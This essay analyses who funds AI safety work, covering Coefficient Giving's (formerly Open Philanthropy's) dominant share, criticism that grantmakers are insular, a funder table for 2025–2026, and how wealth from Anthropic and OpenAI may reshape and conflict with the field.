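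Open Philanthropy believed that outside donors who took its advice could typically find grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next ones Good Ventures would make. If so, many good projects lacked money because a particular donor had declined them, and donors who stayed away because Open Philanthropy was already funding the field were mistaken. But Open Philanthropy was promoting its own advice, so its estimate is not independent.

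At the time, Open Philanthropy was advising over 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and it mentioned no foundations among them. It also offered to draw up each donor's list of grants, connect donors with experts, and help them assess proposals. New donors who accept this help give the field more sources of money, but they add less independent judgement because they rely on the same few specialists. Relying on them may be sensible for someone who knows nothing about AI. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had blind spots and had been slow to expand technical safety research, and it was glad that two other advisers to donors worked independently of it.

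The new name followed in November 2025. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the organisation's reason was that it had begun running funds with several donors and wanted people to distinguish it from Good Ventures. Donors can now support a single cause through separate funds for AI safety, global health, animal welfare and other causes. A foundation that disliked the movement's other interests could therefore fund only AI safety.

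Coefficient's chief executive has admitted that the effective altruist label carries baggage, though Coefficient did not say it wanted to escape the label. If that was part of the purpose, it hasn't worked among people who follow the subject. Ten months later, Astral Codex Ten still introduced Coefficient as "a giant effective altruist funder".

Coefficient told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors in recent years for global health and wellbeing. Its strong ties to effective altruism were not enough to deter those donors. Coefficient gave no comparable figure for AI, but in AI safety it mostly advises donors who then give on their own, and a fundraising total might not include that money. The contrast is therefore not good evidence that the subject matters more to donors than the link with effective altruism.

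### Are the grantmakers insular?

Jason Green-Lowe instead attributes some of the distance between the field and conventional philanthropy to its grantmakers' lack of experience at traditional foundations. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that shut down in 2025 after the field's main funders turned it down. That June he published a survey of AI safety grantmakers' careers at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found none who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Longview did employ Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's nuclear security grants for a decade, but his work at Longview was also on nuclear risk.

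Green-Lowe thought the funders had therefore not adopted some ordinary professional habits. He had helped counties choose which homelessness services to fund, using a written scoring system. For example, a project could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. The results were public. The AI safety funders gave him short letters with no scores. He wanted them to publish weighted criteria and explain any exceptions. He also suspected that staff with research backgrounds favoured research over advocacy.

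He reported several replies:

- One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-run fund in the world had formal criteria.
- Another grantmaker feared that applicants would chase points, perhaps by holding hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff.
- A third had once wanted to estimate how much each project reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates too difficult to get right, so that grantmakers had to rely on judgement.

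Green-Lowe answered that food inspectors use checklists without ruining restaurants, and that a funder could always overrule the score. The funders did have some procedures. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations for its governance grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores on a scale from −5 to +5.

He had an obvious grievance, because Open Philanthropy had told him that it doubted his group's political skills and found its lobbying record too weak. Those are adequate reasons to decline funding. His survey also relied on LinkedIn profiles and short biographies. But he sent drafts to all five funders, and he says none of their corrections affected his main point.

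If he is right about their careers, the field could stay cut off from conventional foundations even if nobody dislikes effective altruism. A programme officer at Ford who becomes curious about AI safety would have no former colleague at these funders to call and no published scores to rely on. Applicants who have always raised money by talking to people who already understand AI risk also get little practice at writing the evaluation plans and logic models that other foundations want. That may be why the consultants could not understand what Angie Normandale's organisation did.

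But more conventional procedures would not necessarily bring in money from conventional foundations. MacArthur's nuclear programme ended after an evaluation of this kind, and most research on AI catastrophe would probably score poorly on a points system too. Hiring a few people from MacArthur or Carnegie would make it easier for the field's funders to talk to conventional foundations, and might help the funders understand why those foundations say no.

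### Who paid in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the field's main private funders expected to give more than three times what they gave the year before. The figures below, in millions of dollars, combine their announcements with rough estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
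| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Five smaller funders | about 20 | about 40 |
| **Total** | **about 555** | **about 1,790** |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **56%** |

Some of these numbers are little more than guesses. Longview's 2026 figure, for example, is twice what Longview moved in the first half of the year. The totals also count some dollars twice, because funders give to one another. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants, and one of the smaller funds gives partly through Manifund.

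Coefficient's $400 million includes only grants it has made public, so its true share in 2025 may have been higher. But the table leaves out governments, the Future of Life Institute, the AI Safety Fund that Packard supports, the Humanity AI coalition, and AI companies' spending on their own research. The shares therefore cover only a group of specialist funders, and Coefficient's share of all AI safety spending must be considerably smaller.

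Coefficient's share drops from 72% to 56%, but nearly all the growth outside it comes from Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. Longview is close to effective altruism, and so is most of the rest of the table if rationalists are counted as part of the same network. Only the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences clearly fall outside it. Counted this way, the network supplied about 98% of the listed money in 2025 and expected to supply about 85% in 2026, with the OpenAI Foundation accounting for almost all of the change. Todd predicted in 2024 that more donors would enter as AI safety became mainstream, and that they would probably cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. There is far more money now, but very little of the increase has come from established foundations.

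A field's overall mix of funding limits how far individual groups can diversify. If one donor supplies 72% of the money, the average group, weighted by budget, gets 72% of its money from that donor, and one group can rely on it less only if others rely on it more. If every grantee in 2025 had refused to take more than half its budget from Coefficient, Coefficient could have placed only about $155 million of its $400 million, because the other funders in the table gave about $155 million. The grantees who told Open Philanthropy that they wanted a minority of their money from any one source wanted something that most of the field could not have.

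New organisations may start out even more dependent on a single donor. Coefficient launched Project Tailwind in 2026 to find founders for AI safety projects, and Astral Codex Ten describes offers of up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. A group that starts with $20 million from one donor will need years before most of its funding comes from others, even if it tries hard to find them.

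Critics of the field have reached similar conclusions about who funds it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's total of more than $1 billion, which Fortune (2025) reported and David Sacks used in his attack, covers several years, so it can't be compared in detail with the table. (Coefficient alone now expects to give about that much in a single year.) A foundation officer who investigated the field would find the concentration equally clear from its supporters and its critics.

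### Money from the AI companies

Much larger sums may be on the way. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Early in 2026, Forbes estimated that each held about 1.8% of the company. At that level, their pledges would be worth about $150 billion, though new investment has probably diluted their stakes.

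Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) explains in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. If a twentieth of that money, about $2 billion a year, went to AI safety, it would exceed the table's total for 2026.

Anthropic's people have many ties to the existing donors. Holden Karnofsky, who built Open Philanthropy's AI programme, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, recalls that he and Dario Amodei spent a car journey as doctoral students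 discussing which charities do the most good. The company matched early employees' donations three to one, and says roughly half its staff take part in donation matching.

The Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism, and employees can spend their money as they like. But a newly rich engineer who wants advice on AI safety will probably go to Coefficient or Longview, because they already offer it. The network extends to Transformer itself, which disclosed in the article that Coefficient is its main funder.

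The effect on other funders depends on whether foundations see these donors as part of effective altruism. If they see Anthropic's staff as independent, the effective altruist share will fall and some cautious funders may come in. If they see them as the same people with a second fortune, the effect will be like doubling the effective altruists' 100 to 200 in the earlier illustration. The second view is already common among the movement's opponents. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that when Anthropic announced a charitable fund in October 2026, the former White House official Taylor Budowich responded by circulating a post Dario Amodei had written in 2010 about how bad an adult's death is compared with an infant's.

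Anthropic plans to give that fund 5% of its shares, which would be worth $75 billion at the listing price. Safety research outside the company may receive little of this money. Anthropic says it will continue its safety work internally and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, possibly including help for workers affected by AI. It has also ruled out lobbying and political donations. The fund could therefore become a partner for foundations interested in jobs and education, while catastrophic risk research would still depend on its present donors.

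The OpenAI Foundation has a better claim to be broadening the field. It owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson values at about $130 billion, and people outside the effective altruist network run its grants. Yet the $250 million it expects to spend in 2026 covers AI's effects on young people as well as biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models, so only part of it addresses catastrophic risk. The foundation is also tied to one of the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise.

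Most other technology donors have chosen different causes. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names Moskovitz and Tallinn as funders of research on threats to humanity. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund disease research that uses AI, Jensen Huang and his wife give computing capacity to scientists, and Sam Altman has supported a large experiment with cash payments. These donors understand AI and could easily find an adviser, so lack of expertise can hardly explain their choices. Altman and Zuckerberg run companies that safety advocates criticise, which may explain those two donors' choices better than any view about effective altruism. AI companies also support research directly, but sometimes on a much smaller scale and tied to their own products. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in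 credits for Tinker, the company's service.

Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies create conflicts of interest that Facebook money mostly did not. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has noted that its employees could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing. According to Transformer, it is reasonable to suspect that groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, will receive little of this money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, already accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation doesn't establish Coefficient's motives, since it has had other reasons to turn down groups, but a foundation that distrusts AI companies might well believe her.

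In *The Flood*, Leicht worries about how the new money will look in politics. He describes AI safety policy in Washington as run by a handful of advocacy organisations that use similar tactics and have every incentive to protect their position. If employees of AI companies give these few organisations millions, he expects opponents to organise against the groups and candidates to avoid the subject altogether. He would prefer the money to support many groups across the political spectrum. His argument is about politicians and campaign spending, but cautious foundations might react similarly to a small field with a very large and visible source of money.

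For a foundation such as MacArthur, which objects to a handful of companies deciding the future of AI, money from those companies' founders could be a stronger deterrent than effective altruism ever was. It would be very hard to tell which of the two had kept a funder away. A foundation officer who declined to join Anthropic's co-founders in funding a safety institute might be avoiding the movement, the industry or both, and could say "it does not fit our current priorities" in any of these cases.

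The fortunes could also collapse. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and one of them put the chance at 10% or more. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed too, so several of the field's main sources of money might shrink together. Foundations that had stayed out because others were paying would then have a reason to come in. But a crash would also make advanced AI seem less urgent, so nobody would know which change the foundations were responding to. The same problem arose when FTX failed, because ChatGPT made AI seem more urgent that same month.
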